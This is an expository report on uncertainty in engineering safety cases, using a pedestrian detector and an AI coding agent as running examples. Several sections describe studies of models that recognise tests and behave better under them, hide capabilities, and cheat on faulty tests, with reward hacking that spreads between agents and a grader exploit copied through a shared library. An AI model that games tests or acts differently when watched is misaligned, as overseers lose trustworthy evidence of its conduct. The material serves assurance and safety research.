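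Inability claims can also become false as a model improves, whereas improving a pedestrian detector strengthens its safety case. DeepMind's reviewers observe that AI developers are working to add many of the abilities the argument assumes are absent, because a model that is more aware of its situation is a more useful product. They recommend stating in the safety case which observed behaviour would make it invalid.

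### Models that recognise a test

Developers and outside testers have reported models that write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, and some of these models behave better when they write this. The nearest category is dataset shift, because test inputs differ from real ones in a way that affects the result.

Suppose the coding agent disables a safety check in 1% of real tasks. It recognises 90% of test tasks as tests and never disables a check in those, but it treats the other 10% like real work. In 10,000 test tasks, testers would find about ten disabled checks. The measured rate would be 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%, far below the true rate of 1%.

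The team cannot correct this estimate by reweighting, as it could for night scenes, because it cannot see which tests the model recognised. The model's written reasoning gives some indication, but it can leave out the real causes of the model's behaviour. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars also recognised emissions tests, and ran the exhaust controls fully only during them. Investigators could look for a rule that engineers had written, but training may produce similar behaviour in a language model without anyone writing a rule.

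If a model can recognize tests, its failures are also weaker evidence of inability. It might fail a test of stealth because it lacks stealth or because it has enough to hide the ability, and the score would be the same. For the agent's ordinary work, the car company can partly avoid this problem by having engineers inspect a random sample of real changes the agent has made, much as a detector team labels fresh images from the road. This works for finding disabled safety checks, but a developer cannot wait for severe harm to appear in a sample.

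### Repeated and reworded questions

A language model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. The closest category for this is aleatoric uncertainty, but that term describes randomness in the world. This randomness usually comes from how the software picks each next word, and developers can reduce it with a setting.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such inconsistency remains on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

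Much of this drop comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the scores are not typical error rates. The difference between the single-try rate and the consistent rate still matters for a safety argument, because an engineer who asks the model one question depends on the first, while an automatic process that asks it similar questions every night depends on the second.

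A wording that causes an error resembles a triggering condition such as fog. Engineers can name, count and avoid fog, but two wordings with the same meaning may differ only in ways that no one would think to list.

Newer models seem less sensitive to wording. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They measured how much the choices varied across repeats of the same prompt and, separately, across changes that should make no difference, such as writing "5 in 10 times" for "50%". Newer models were generally more stable on both measures. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute this to the models calculating the expected payoff, which does not depend on the wording. This stability may not extend to tasks without a formula. Some of the newer models also paid surprisingly little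 attention to details such as legal constraints, so a model can be stable because it ignores something that should change its answer.

### Agents that copy one another

The closest existing category is a shared cause of failure, such as fog that affects two sensors at once. With agents, however, one component's output can change how the others behave.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In other runs, agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated,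 compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These figures come from one OpenAI model. Several other models also cheated far more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the 94% figure does not apply to other work. The effect itself is well supported, because Vaid changed one feature of the record at a time.

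Catching cheats gave only partial protection against further cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but the code stayed in the record, 34% of the agents that saw the code still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came before the system had accepted a cheat, but much less well afterwards.

Suppose 16 coding agents at the car company share such a record, and each has the same 7% chance of cheating in the first round as an agent working alone. The chance that at least one cheats in that round is 69%. If the automatic check accepts that cheat and the other agents read it, nearly all of them may cheat in the second round. A test of one agent would have measured only the 7% rate. No fixed distribution of inputs describes this situation, because the agents write part of one another's input.

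Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment with a similar outcome but no planted cheat. A hundred agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems and solved 37 correctly in about an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved. In another case, misbehaviour appeared to be highly correlated across copies of a model. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes from that case that the monitor should be a different model from the one it monitors, ideally from a different family.

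### New tools and instructions after assessment

Replacing a camera falls under Czarnecki and Salay's operational domain factor, and the order for the new part can prompt a reviewer to reopen the safety case. But a language model's users can change its instructions in every conversation, and an administrator can give it a new tool in minutes, all without changing the model's name or version number.

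Small changes to a model's instructions can have large effects on its behavior. In one of Vaid's experiments, lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents in teams, whose instructions lacked that sentence, cheated in 4 of 68 cases. Neither group had any earlier work to copy. The sentence was true and did not mention cheating, so a reviewer comparing the two sets of instructions could easily have called the difference harmless.

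A model's behavior can change during a conversation without anyone deciding to change it. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The safety of a long conversation may therefore depend on what happened earlier in it, which a test that starts from an empty conversation leaves out.

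### Uncertainty estimates on ambiguous questions

The model's own uncertainty might reveal some of these problems. Most estimates of a language model's uncertainty are based on whether it gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. *Semantic entropy*, for example, is the entropy of the answers after they are grouped by meaning. Whether this approach works depends on how many right answers the question has.

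Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, compare two medical questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one answer, insulin. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several. They write the total uncertainty as:

total = *H*(*p*\*) + KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*)

Here *p*\* is the true distribution of answers and *p* is the model's. The first term, the entropy of *p*\*, is the aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, which measures how far *p* is from *p*\*, is the epistemic uncertainty.

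If there is only one right answer, the first term is zero and the second, epistemic uncertainty, becomes −log *p*(right answer). A model that spreads its probability over many answers cannot assign much to the right one, so high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. Low entropy does not guarantee low epistemic uncertainty, because a model can be confident and wrong, but this cannot happen often if the model's average error is low.

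When a question can have several right answers, no formula that uses only a model's output can measure its epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model gives two drugs a probability of 50% each. If that is the true distribution, the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If only the first drug is right, the epistemic uncertainty is one bit, even though the model's output is the same.

Tomov and colleagues tested this on one set of questions that each have a single answer and two sets of questions that each have several. Each score below is the probability that a method correctly ranks two questions by their true epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover six models, except that the ensemble combines three at a time.

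| | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA\* (several) | AmbigQA\* (several) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Many methods ranked the most ambiguous questions in reverse order. The models had only 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the "true" distributions came from how often facts appear together in Wikipedia, which reflects what people write about as well as what is correct. Larger models might score better, but the argument about the two drugs does not depend on model size.

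*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) generates several clarifications of a question and compares the answers. This helps when the question is vague, but not when a clear question has several good answers, such as when several drugs are suitable. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) instead measures how strongly a prediction would respond to small changes in the model's parameters. Its combined estimate did best on questions where plausible answers conflict, though its score for picking out correct answers was only 0.63. On TriviaQA, where the consistency methods work, it was close to chance.

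*Position*, a 2026 conference paper, objects more broadly that most current methods measure whether a model's answers agree with each other, so they miss stable but false answers. Agreement within an ensemble of detectors can hide a shared error in much the same way. Many different programs can be correct for the coding agent's task, so its answers may vary without any being wrong, and identical answers may share a bug. The engineers would learn more by running the code against tests the agent has not seen.

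### Wider boundaries or new categories

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that established safety methods carry over to frontier AI. They criticise safety cases that rely mainly on the developer having found no problems at release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. Their example safety case covers two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and *deceptive alignment*, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, it lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. They would add hazard logs and a named person who accepts the remaining risk. They concede that many quantitative methods may not work well.

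On this view, the mistake is to treat the model alone as the system. Once the boundary takes in the tools, instructions, other agents and human reviewers, each source of uncertainty weakens a familiar type of assertion. The mapping here is a synthesis:

| Source | Assertion in the wider system | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended use | Context: access limits cover what people will do with the model | Uses that nobody has invented yet |
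| Ability not brought out | Solution: testers tried as hard as a determined user would | The best method that nobody tried |
| Test recognition | Solution: behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use | Which tests the model recognised |
| Rewording | Inference: a good average means good answers where errors are dangerous | Which wordings cause errors |
| Copying between agents | Inference: agents that are safe alone are safe together | How behaviour spreads in a team of the real size |
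| New tools and instructions | Context: people use the configuration that was assessed | The effect of changes that users make themselves |

Other researchers want new categories. *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (2024) proposed a framework for sorting the sources of uncertainty across a language model's lifecycle. Vaid argues that researchers have treated reward hacking as a property of a single model, and that testing agents in isolation misses reward hacking that spreads between them. Engineers also use a list of sources to decide what to check. A team that worked carefully through Czarnecki and Salay's seven factors would check the camera, the labels and the weather, but would have no reason to check whether the component can recognise a test.

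The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns where to record a gap and the other how to find it. Feakins and colleagues are persuasive about where to record gaps, since every row of the table fits an existing type of assertion. But a team that only redraws its diagram with a wider boundary may never think of the entries in the last column. Test recognition most deserves its own category, because it weakens the tests a team would use to investigate the other sources.

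### A gap in a capability claim

DeepMind's argument about stealth gives a concrete case. Its reviewers listed their doubts and attached them to individual steps. In the format used for the detector, one of those doubts could read:

| | Stealth that testing did not bring out |
|---|---|
| Assertion affected | Asserted solution: failure on the stand-in tasks shows that the model lacks the stealth needed to cause severe harm in internal deployment |
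| Missing knowledge | How well the model would do with better prompts, more attempts and the tools that employees give it, and whether it recognised the tasks as tests |
| Possible counter-evidence | Success on the same tasks after specialists improve the prompts or train the model on similar ones |
| Response | Repeat the tests with those methods; keep the model away from systems that release software until the results are in; reassess after any new tool or model version |
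| What would close it | Nothing known; continued failure under stronger methods would narrow it |

The developer can assess part of this gap by measuring how much scores rise as specialists put in more effort. A score that stops rising is better evidence than a single low score, although the specialists may have run out of ideas.

The developer may find it easier to reduce how much depends on the claim. If an independent reviewer checks every change the model makes, and new software goes first to a few machines that engineers can quickly restore, being wrong about the model's stealth does less damage. These precautions would also limit accidents like CrowdStrike's, which the claim about stealth does not address.

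## Combining gaps and putting numbers on them

A safety case for the pedestrian detector would contain dozens of deficit records, and somebody has to judge them together. The simplest method is to count the gaps that are still open. Another is to give each claim a probability and multiply the probabilities. Both methods can give badly wrong results when several gaps have the same cause.

### One labelling fault, three claims

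Suppose the labellers overlooked distant people in the rain. As with the woman crossing 80 metres ahead, this weakens both the claim that the network was trained adequately and the claim about the 7% limit. The calibration set has the same omissions, so the detector's low scores for these people look accurate. The three deficits on the team's list therefore all come from the same labelling fault.

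Counting also fails when the gaps are unrelated, because they differ in importance. Graydon's warning about tallies of defeaters applies to deficits too.

Multiplication gives a definite answer, but it assumes independence. Suppose each of the three claims has a 5% chance of being false:

| | Independent causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim is false | 14.3% | 5% |
| All three are false | 0.0125% | 5% |

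Assuming independence makes the argument look weaker than it is if the argument needs all three claims. If the claims are supposed to back each other up, the assumption understates the chance that all three fail by a factor of 400.

Hawkins and colleagues warn that separate lines of argument may share deficits, which they call "common modes of failure in the argument". They want safety-case writers to look for these across the whole confidence argument, because examining each assertion alone will not reveal them. Shared deficits also matter when one part of the argument compensates for a gap in another. For example, a team might accept doubtful training labels because testing would expose a badly trained network, but that reasoning fails if the same people labelled the test images. A deficit record should therefore name the suspected cause as well as the affected assertion, so that a reviewer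 can sort deficits by cause.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, the calculus that Herd and colleagues used for the traffic-cone detector, keeps a lack of evidence separate from evidence against a claim. Belief and disbelief come from the counts:

belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + *W*)

disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + *W*)

Uncertainty is what remains after subtracting belief and disbelief from 1. As in the cone example, *r* and *s* count successes and failures, and *W* is 2. If the detector finds 98 of 100 labelled pedestrians, belief is 98 ÷ (98 + 2 + 2) = 0.961, and disbelief and uncertainty are both 0.020.

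This opinion takes the labels for granted. *Trust discounting* corrects for a doubtful source by multiplying belief and disbelief by the trust in that source, and moving the remainder to uncertainty. With a trust of 0.9 in the labels:

belief = 0.9 × 0.961 = 0.865

disbelief = 0.9 × 0.020 = 0.018

uncertainty = 1 − 0.865 − 0.018 ≈ 0.118

Each opinion corresponds to a probability distribution for the detector's true success rate. Discounting lowers the bottom of the 95% interval from about 93% to about 76%, as if the team had tested 15 pedestrians instead of 100.

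Discounting leaves belief at 49 times disbelief, so it cannot represent which way the labels err. If the labellers tend to overlook the same people the detector misses, the true miss rate is probably above 2%, and the team needs an audit to find out by how much.

The team also has to avoid counting the same doubt more than once. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the labels are sound, and three claims would all fail if they weren't. If the labels are sound, each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all three are true is therefore 0.9 × 0.95³, or 77%. Discounting each claim separately for the labels gives (0.9 × 0.95)³, or 63%.

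### Tests on traffic signs

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, applied the method to a neural network that recognises German traffic signs. They concentrated on construction signs, because a car on a motorway should return control to the driver when it reaches roadworks. The network found 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test set, a recall of 98%. (*Recall* is the share of real signs that the network finds.)

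Herd and Burton then added doubts one at a time. Allowing for the size of the sample gave a lower bound of 95.6%. They described this as the lower end of a 95% interval, though their formulas give about 96.2% for that end. Discounting by a measure of the network's calibration reduced the lower bound to 94%. Finally, they varied how much of the operational design domain they assumed the data set covers. The lower bound was 91% at 99% coverage and 70% at 90% coverage.

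Herd and Burton conclude that single figures for such metrics tend to overstate performance, and that a safety argument should assume a recall of at most 94%. The caution is sensible, but the experiment did not measure recall on new roads, so it cannot show that 98% was too high. Trust discounting can only add uncertainty, so the lower bound had to fall. Their use of calibration is also debatable, since a poorly calibrated network would still have found the same 470 signs. They acknowledge that further empirical work is needed to establish how well the resulting distributions match the real statistical uncertainty.

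Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, extended the calculus to the argument's assumptions. They combined three opinions about a similar sign recogniser:

| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions about camera and weather hold | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 |
| The system meets its requirements if they hold | 0.977 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
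| The system meets its requirements if they fail | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first row expresses an expert's judgement of "very likely true with high confidence" in numbers. The last row represents complete ignorance about violated assumptions, including triggering conditions that nobody has identified. The combined opinion had a belief of 0.89, an uncertainty of 0.092, an expected value of 98% and a lower bound of 89.6%.

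The expected value is surprisingly high because the calculus apparently counted almost all of the uncertain 9% as success, although nobody knew what the system would do when its assumptions failed. An ordinary calculation that gives the system an even chance of success in that case yields 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or about 94%. A safety case that reported only the expected value would omit how much was unknown, which the calculus was supposed to show.

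### Implausible results

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested 12 methods of calculating confidence. They reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. They found counterexamples for nine methods. Two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce, and the third had an unsuitable one.

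One method gave a score of 0.80 to the claim that a system's 21 hazards were under control. Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence for one hazard with strongly negative evidence. The score fell only to 0.77, and the method still accepted the argument. They then described 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score dropped to 0.08, and the method rejected the argument.

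Another method calculated 90% confidence that a system was safe, and lowering the confidence that its hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced the result only to 86%. A third method used a questionnaire that checked whether there was information on the competence of the people who compiled the hazard log, so two engineers with a documented history of incompetence could earn the top score.

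Two of the nine methods follow subjective logic in separating belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Herd and Burton's trust discounting avoids the first problem, because very low trust in a source removes most of the belief. Pooled counts can still hide poor performance on a small group of cases. If the detector finds 960 of 980 fully visible pedestrians but only five of 20 whose legs are hidden, the pooled belief is 0.963.

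Graydon and Holloway argue that it would take empirical studies to show that the counterexamples are rare exceptions and the methods are usually accurate. They suggest testing whether different analysts get similar results, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether low confidence goes with more accidents. They also disagree that some number is better than none, because readers may trust a precise figure more than they should. Herd and colleagues accept that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it calculates, and conclude that safety-case writers must identify doubts about the evidence and include them in the argument.

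### Resolving doubts before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby trace most of the implausible results to methods that use one number both to decide whether an argument is sound and to measure its strength. Their approach separates the two tasks. They introduced it in a manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), after seeing existing safety cases "floundering" when applied to autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

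In Assurance 2.0, the subclaims in each step must together guarantee the claim they support. A *side-claim* states the conditions for this, for example that the hazard list is complete. Anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the argument. Once someone makes the doubt specific, it becomes a *defeater*, with its own argument and evidence.

Suppose a reviewer attaches this defeater to the detector's test results: "The labellers overlooked distant people in the rain." Until the team has investigated, the claim about the miss rate counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. Twenty well-supported claims elsewhere cannot outvote it. As Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain, there are three ways to resolve a defeater:

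- The team confirms it, for instance by finding many omissions in a relabelled sample. It then has to correct the labels and repeat the test.
- The team refutes it with evidence that the labels are sound. The defeater stays in the file as a comment, for later reviewers who have the same worry.
- The team accepts it as a residual doubt, after showing that its likelihood and worst consequences are together below a stated threshold.

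The argument passes when the team is confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Small doubts can still add up. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of unresolved warnings from a code-checking program, where ten might be acceptable but a hundred would not. Doubts can also share a cause, so ten accepted doubts about work by the same labellers could all prove justified at once.

### One set of numbers, six answers

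Only after this process do Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence, and they have recently changed how they do it. In 2024 they multiplied the confidence in each claim, or added up the doubts. Both calculations had the odd effect that deleting a branch of the argument raised the result. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either for general use. They now choose a formula according to how the claims are related. For three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the results vary widely:

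| Relation between the claims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | 1 − sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product | 0.61 |
| All needed, each depends on those before it | Product of conditional confidences | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part | Average | 0.85 |
| Each removes doubts that a stronger one already removes | Highest value | 0.90 |
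| Each removes doubts independently | 1 − product of doubts | 0.997 |

The third row uses extra information, namely confidences of 0.89 and 0.95 in the second and third claims given the earlier ones.

The last two rows show how much a shared labelling fault can increase the remaining doubt about the detector. The doubt is 0.3% if three tests look for the same weakness independently, but 10% if they all rely on the same labels and can catch only the same problems.

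Dependence also matters in safety cases for frontier AI. Barrett and colleagues examined a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer would have to detect a new kind of cyberattack (48% confidence), revise the safety case (81%) and take the system offline (56%). The doubts add up to more than 100%, which leaves zero confidence in the whole claim, while multiplying the three confidences gives 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider 22% exactly right, because each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps succeed.

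Their method also handles Graydon and Holloway's example of the distrusted hazard list. The list's completeness is a side-claim, so 0.1% confidence in it would make the argument unsound before any calculation. If someone calculated anyway, the method would give 90% × 0.1% = 0.09%, which is far more plausible than 86%.

The new method can still produce strange results. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an independent analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%. With only 90% confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, the result falls to 89.5%, lower than for testing alone. Yet Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula for overlapping evidence gives 95% even if the second method merely repeats the first.

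In their March revision of the report, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) recommend the calculation as an additional tool for comparing cost with confidence and for finding weak parts of an argument, while soundness and the search for defeaters remain the main criteria. The evidence does not support a larger role. Their reply to Graydon and Holloway consists of worked examples and does not include the tests of repeatability and predictive power that the two had called for. The 2025 report also cites interviews in which practitioners doubted that anyone could reduce a nuanced assessment to a number.

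### Matching the method to the uncertainty

Subjective logic works best where the team can count something, and defeaters work best where someone has to make a judgement. Applied to the detector, the two approaches compare as follows:

| Source of uncertainty | Subjective logic | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Too few test images | Converts the count directly into uncertainty | Someone must judge whether the count is high enough |
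| Faulty labels | Can discount the results if an audit supplies a trust value | A reviewer can attach one doubt to every claim that uses the labels |
| Vague definition of "pedestrian" | Has no count to start from, so an expert must supply the numbers | The claim stays unsupported until someone settles the definition |
| Conditions that nobody has listed | Can represent complete ignorance, but the expected value may hide it | A reviewer can challenge the completeness of the list, but cannot name what is missing |
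| Changed conditions | New counts can update the opinion | New evidence can reopen a doubt that the team had refuted |

A team can use defeaters to find which claims share a cause, then use subjective logic to measure the doubts for which it has data. Herd and colleagues' work on traffic signs fits this order because it connects subjective-logic opinions to Assurance 2.0's search for doubts.

The strict standard of Assurance 2.0 is hard to meet for a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding of how the given system works", and their 2024 paper mainly addresses conventional systems such as flight control. Suppose a reviewer objects that the network may rely on a feature the team has not thought of. The team cannot refute this objection by testing the features it has thought of, and it cannot accept it as a residual doubt without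 estimating how often such a feature would cause a miss. The claim that the detector is safe therefore stays unsupported.

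## Gaps that can be named but not judged

The possibility that the network relies on a feature nobody has thought of is a gap that a reviewer can record but not assess. Three questions, based on the conditions that Hawkins and colleagues set for tolerating a deficit, show where each kind of gap causes trouble:

- Can someone state the gap at a particular assertion?
- Can someone judge how likely counter-evidence is?
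- Can someone judge how sensitive the argument is to the assertion?

### Every category against the three questions

The ratings below are a synthesis. To "judge" a gap means to give a range that a sceptical reviewer could check. The last row is about the coding agent, and the other rows are about the pedestrian detector.

| Source of the gap | Stated at an assertion? | Likelihood of counter-evidence? | Sensitivity of the argument? |
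|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness expressed as a rate | Yes | Yes, by counting | Yes, by recalculating the risk with a higher rate |
| Lack of knowledge about a named condition, such as hidden legs | Yes | Yes, by testing that condition | Yes |
| Unknown triggering conditions | Only in general terms | In part: how often new kinds appear | No |
| Vague definition of "pedestrian" | Yes | In part: how many cases are in dispute | Yes, by scoring under each definition |
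| Disputed standard of acceptable behaviour | Yes, as a decision | Does not apply | Yes, by checking each standard |
| Sensor limits | Yes | Yes, by inspection and testing | Yes |
| Faulty labels | Yes | Yes, except for people whom no reference sensor can detect | Yes |
| Covariate or prior probability shift | Yes | Yes, if the test set covers the new inputs and each class looks the same | Yes |
| Concept shift without fresh labels | Yes | No | Yes, for a supposed size of change |
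| Bias shared by an ensemble | Yes | Only for groups that someone has named | Yes, and it is often high |
| Calibration on unrepresentative data | Yes | Yes, with fresh labels | Yes, by testing how the planner uses the scores |
| Different behaviour under test | Yes | No, if tests are the only evidence | In part, through limits on access |

The likelihood question is more often unanswerable than the sensitivity question, because likelihood depends on facts about the road or the network, while sensitivity depends largely on how the team has designed the vehicle and the argument. A "yes" in the last column means only that someone can work out the sensitivity, which may be far too high.

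### Where the questions fail

**Unknown triggering conditions** make the first question hard to answer. A team can write "the list of triggering conditions is incomplete", but that is true of every vehicle on a public road and too general to guide a search. The team cannot answer the sensitivity question either, because an unlisted style of rucksack might make no difference, while an unlisted kind of glare could stop the camera from detecting anyone in the street.

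The likelihood of counter-evidence cannot be judged for **a disputed standard**, because there is nothing to discover. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, note that no criterion for "safe enough" is universally accepted. Many people ask for a car at least as safe as a human driver, but others would compare it only with unimpaired drivers or demand no at-fault crashes. The team can still judge sensitivity. Suppose human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, unimpaired drivers 0.7, and the car 0.8. The car passes the first comparison and fails the second, so the decision to release it depends entirely on which comparison applies.

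**Concept shift without fresh labels** is a gap whose likelihood the team cannot judge, because the camera images need not change when, for example, a new playground brings more children behind parked vans. The team can still calculate how large a change its safety argument can tolerate. If children stand behind 2% of vans and the speed limit past vans is safe enough for up to 5%, the claim holds until the share exceeds two and a half times its current level. To find out whether the share has risen, the team would need another source, such as the town's planning office or a camera across the street.

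**Bias shared by an ensemble** is a gap whose likelihood cannot be judged for any group that nobody has named, because the members' agreement looks the same whether they are all right or all wrong. The chance that every member fails together can be extremely sensitive to this bias. If five networks each miss 5% of pedestrians, all five miss the same pedestrian about three times in ten million when their errors are independent, and 5% of the time when they share every error.

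**Different behaviour under test** undermines testing, the usual way of answering the likelihood question. If the coding agent recognises most tests, running ten times as many gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves when it recognises a test. Sensitivity is easier to judge, because the company knows which systems the agent can reach, but this still assumes that the agent is unable to get around the limits on its access.

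### Estimating how often something new appears

The likelihood of any particular unknown condition can't be measured, but the combined likelihood of all unknown conditions can be estimated. Safety engineers need the combined figure to assess, under ISO 21448, whether a vehicle is sufficiently unlikely to meet an unknown hazardous scenario. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

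A simple estimate comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts:

chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of encounters

Suppose a team logs 5,000 encounters with people on the road and sorts them into kinds. If 25 kinds appear exactly once, about 0.5% of future encounters (25 ÷ 5,000) will be of kinds not in the log.

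*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) gives an explanation that needs no advanced mathematics. Of the 5,000 encounters in the log, 25 are of a kind that appears only once, so each would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 4,999. If all encounters are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the share of such encounters equals, on average, the chance that the 5,000th encounter is of a kind not seen in the first 4,999.

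Koopman and Wagner's argument about rare events shows why the kinds of event that testing misses matter. Suppose there are 50 kinds of dangerous event, each of which happens once per 100 million miles on average. A team that drives 100 million miles has a 37% chance of missing each kind, so it will miss about 18 of them. Each missed kind is rare, but together they occur about once every 5.4 million miles. The team will also have seen about 18 of the 50 kinds exactly once, and dividing that count by the miles driven gives the Good-Turing estimate of how often the missed kinds occur.

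The estimate also improves the claim in the safety argument. "The list of kinds is complete" is almost certainly false if 0.5% of encounters are new. "New kinds make up about 0.5% of encounters" is a claim that the team can check and use:

failure rate = 99.5% × rate on known kinds + 0.5% × rate on new kinds

If the detector fails in 0.05% of encounters with known kinds, and new kinds make up 0.5% of all encounters, it can fail in at most about 10% of encounters with new kinds and still meet the overall limit of 0.1%. The team has no data on how often it fails on new kinds. If the team assumes that it always does, the overall failure rate is 0.55%. If new kinds made up only 0.05% of encounters in a longer log, the detector would just meet the limit even under this assumption.

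### Limits of the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the cars will keep meeting the same kinds of things at the same rates. The old log is no longer representative when the fleet moves to another town or a new kind of scooter goes on sale. Clustered encounters also distort the estimate. If the cars record 30 people in costume at one carnival, costumes no longer count as a kind seen once, even though the cars have met them on only one occasion.

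The team must also agree on what counts as a kind, because the estimate depends on it. If the team sorts people only into adults and children, no kind will appear just once in the log and the estimate will be zero. If it records clothing, posture, lighting and the exact position of every parked car, each encounter will be unique and the estimate will be 100%. The formula can't be used to choose between these schemes. The kinds should reflect the differences that affect the detector, but the team knows only some of them.

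Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, demonstrated this dependence with motion-sensor recordings from two people. They measured the share of the data in states with too few examples. Sorting the same 1,533 recordings by activity gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. The share of data in states with too few examples grew each time.

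Pal and colleagues divided another set of recordings more finely and found that about 95% of the data lay in states with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and concluded that such blind spots are a general property of machine learning in use. The match is weak evidence for that, because few codes will have as many as five patients when 275 admissions are spread over many codes, and a coarser set of codes would have given a lower figure. Their calculations also used each state's observed share of the data as its probability. This gives unseen states a probability of zero, so the results are not Good-Turing estimates of what is missing.

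Small unseen probabilities can also be hard to estimate to within a small percentage of their true value. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no method can do this for every possible distribution, however large the sample. Their proof constructs pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples although the unseen probability is 40% higher in one than in the other. The theorem does not show that large errors are common, and the Good-Turing estimate does become reliable in this sense for heavy-tailed distributions, in which many rare kinds together make up a substantial share of encounters. However, Koopman and Wagner expect that a heavy tail of triggering conditions could make it too expensive to find enough of them before release.

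Most importantly, the estimate does not measure severity. The 0.5% might consist of unusual hats or of people lying in the road. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) makes a similar point about ISO 21448's four areas, whose sizes represent the number of scenarios, not their risk. Pal and colleagues add risk weights, such as 0.2 for walking and 1.0 for a fall, but they chose these by hand as an illustration, and nobody can choose a weight for a kind that has never been seen.

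The log can also be incomplete. A log built from the detector's output omits anyone the detector misses, so the team needs a separate sensor or human reviewers to compile the log.

### Making the argument depend less on the gap

When nobody can judge how likely counter-evidence is, the team can try to reduce its effect. Gansch and Adee put prevention first, meaning simple designs and a restricted operational design domain. Lower speed, for example, helps whatever the unknown condition turns out to be. With braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and little more than 1 metre from 15 km/h, not counting reaction time. A late detection is therefore far less dangerous at the lower speed.

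A narrower domain helps only if the vehicle stays inside it. Koopman and Wagner list departures from the domain among the basic sources of uncertainty, since a car that meets something unforeseen may not detect that it has left. A fenced site with one gate avoids most of this problem, but a rule against driving in fog does not if the car has to detect fog with the camera that fog impairs.

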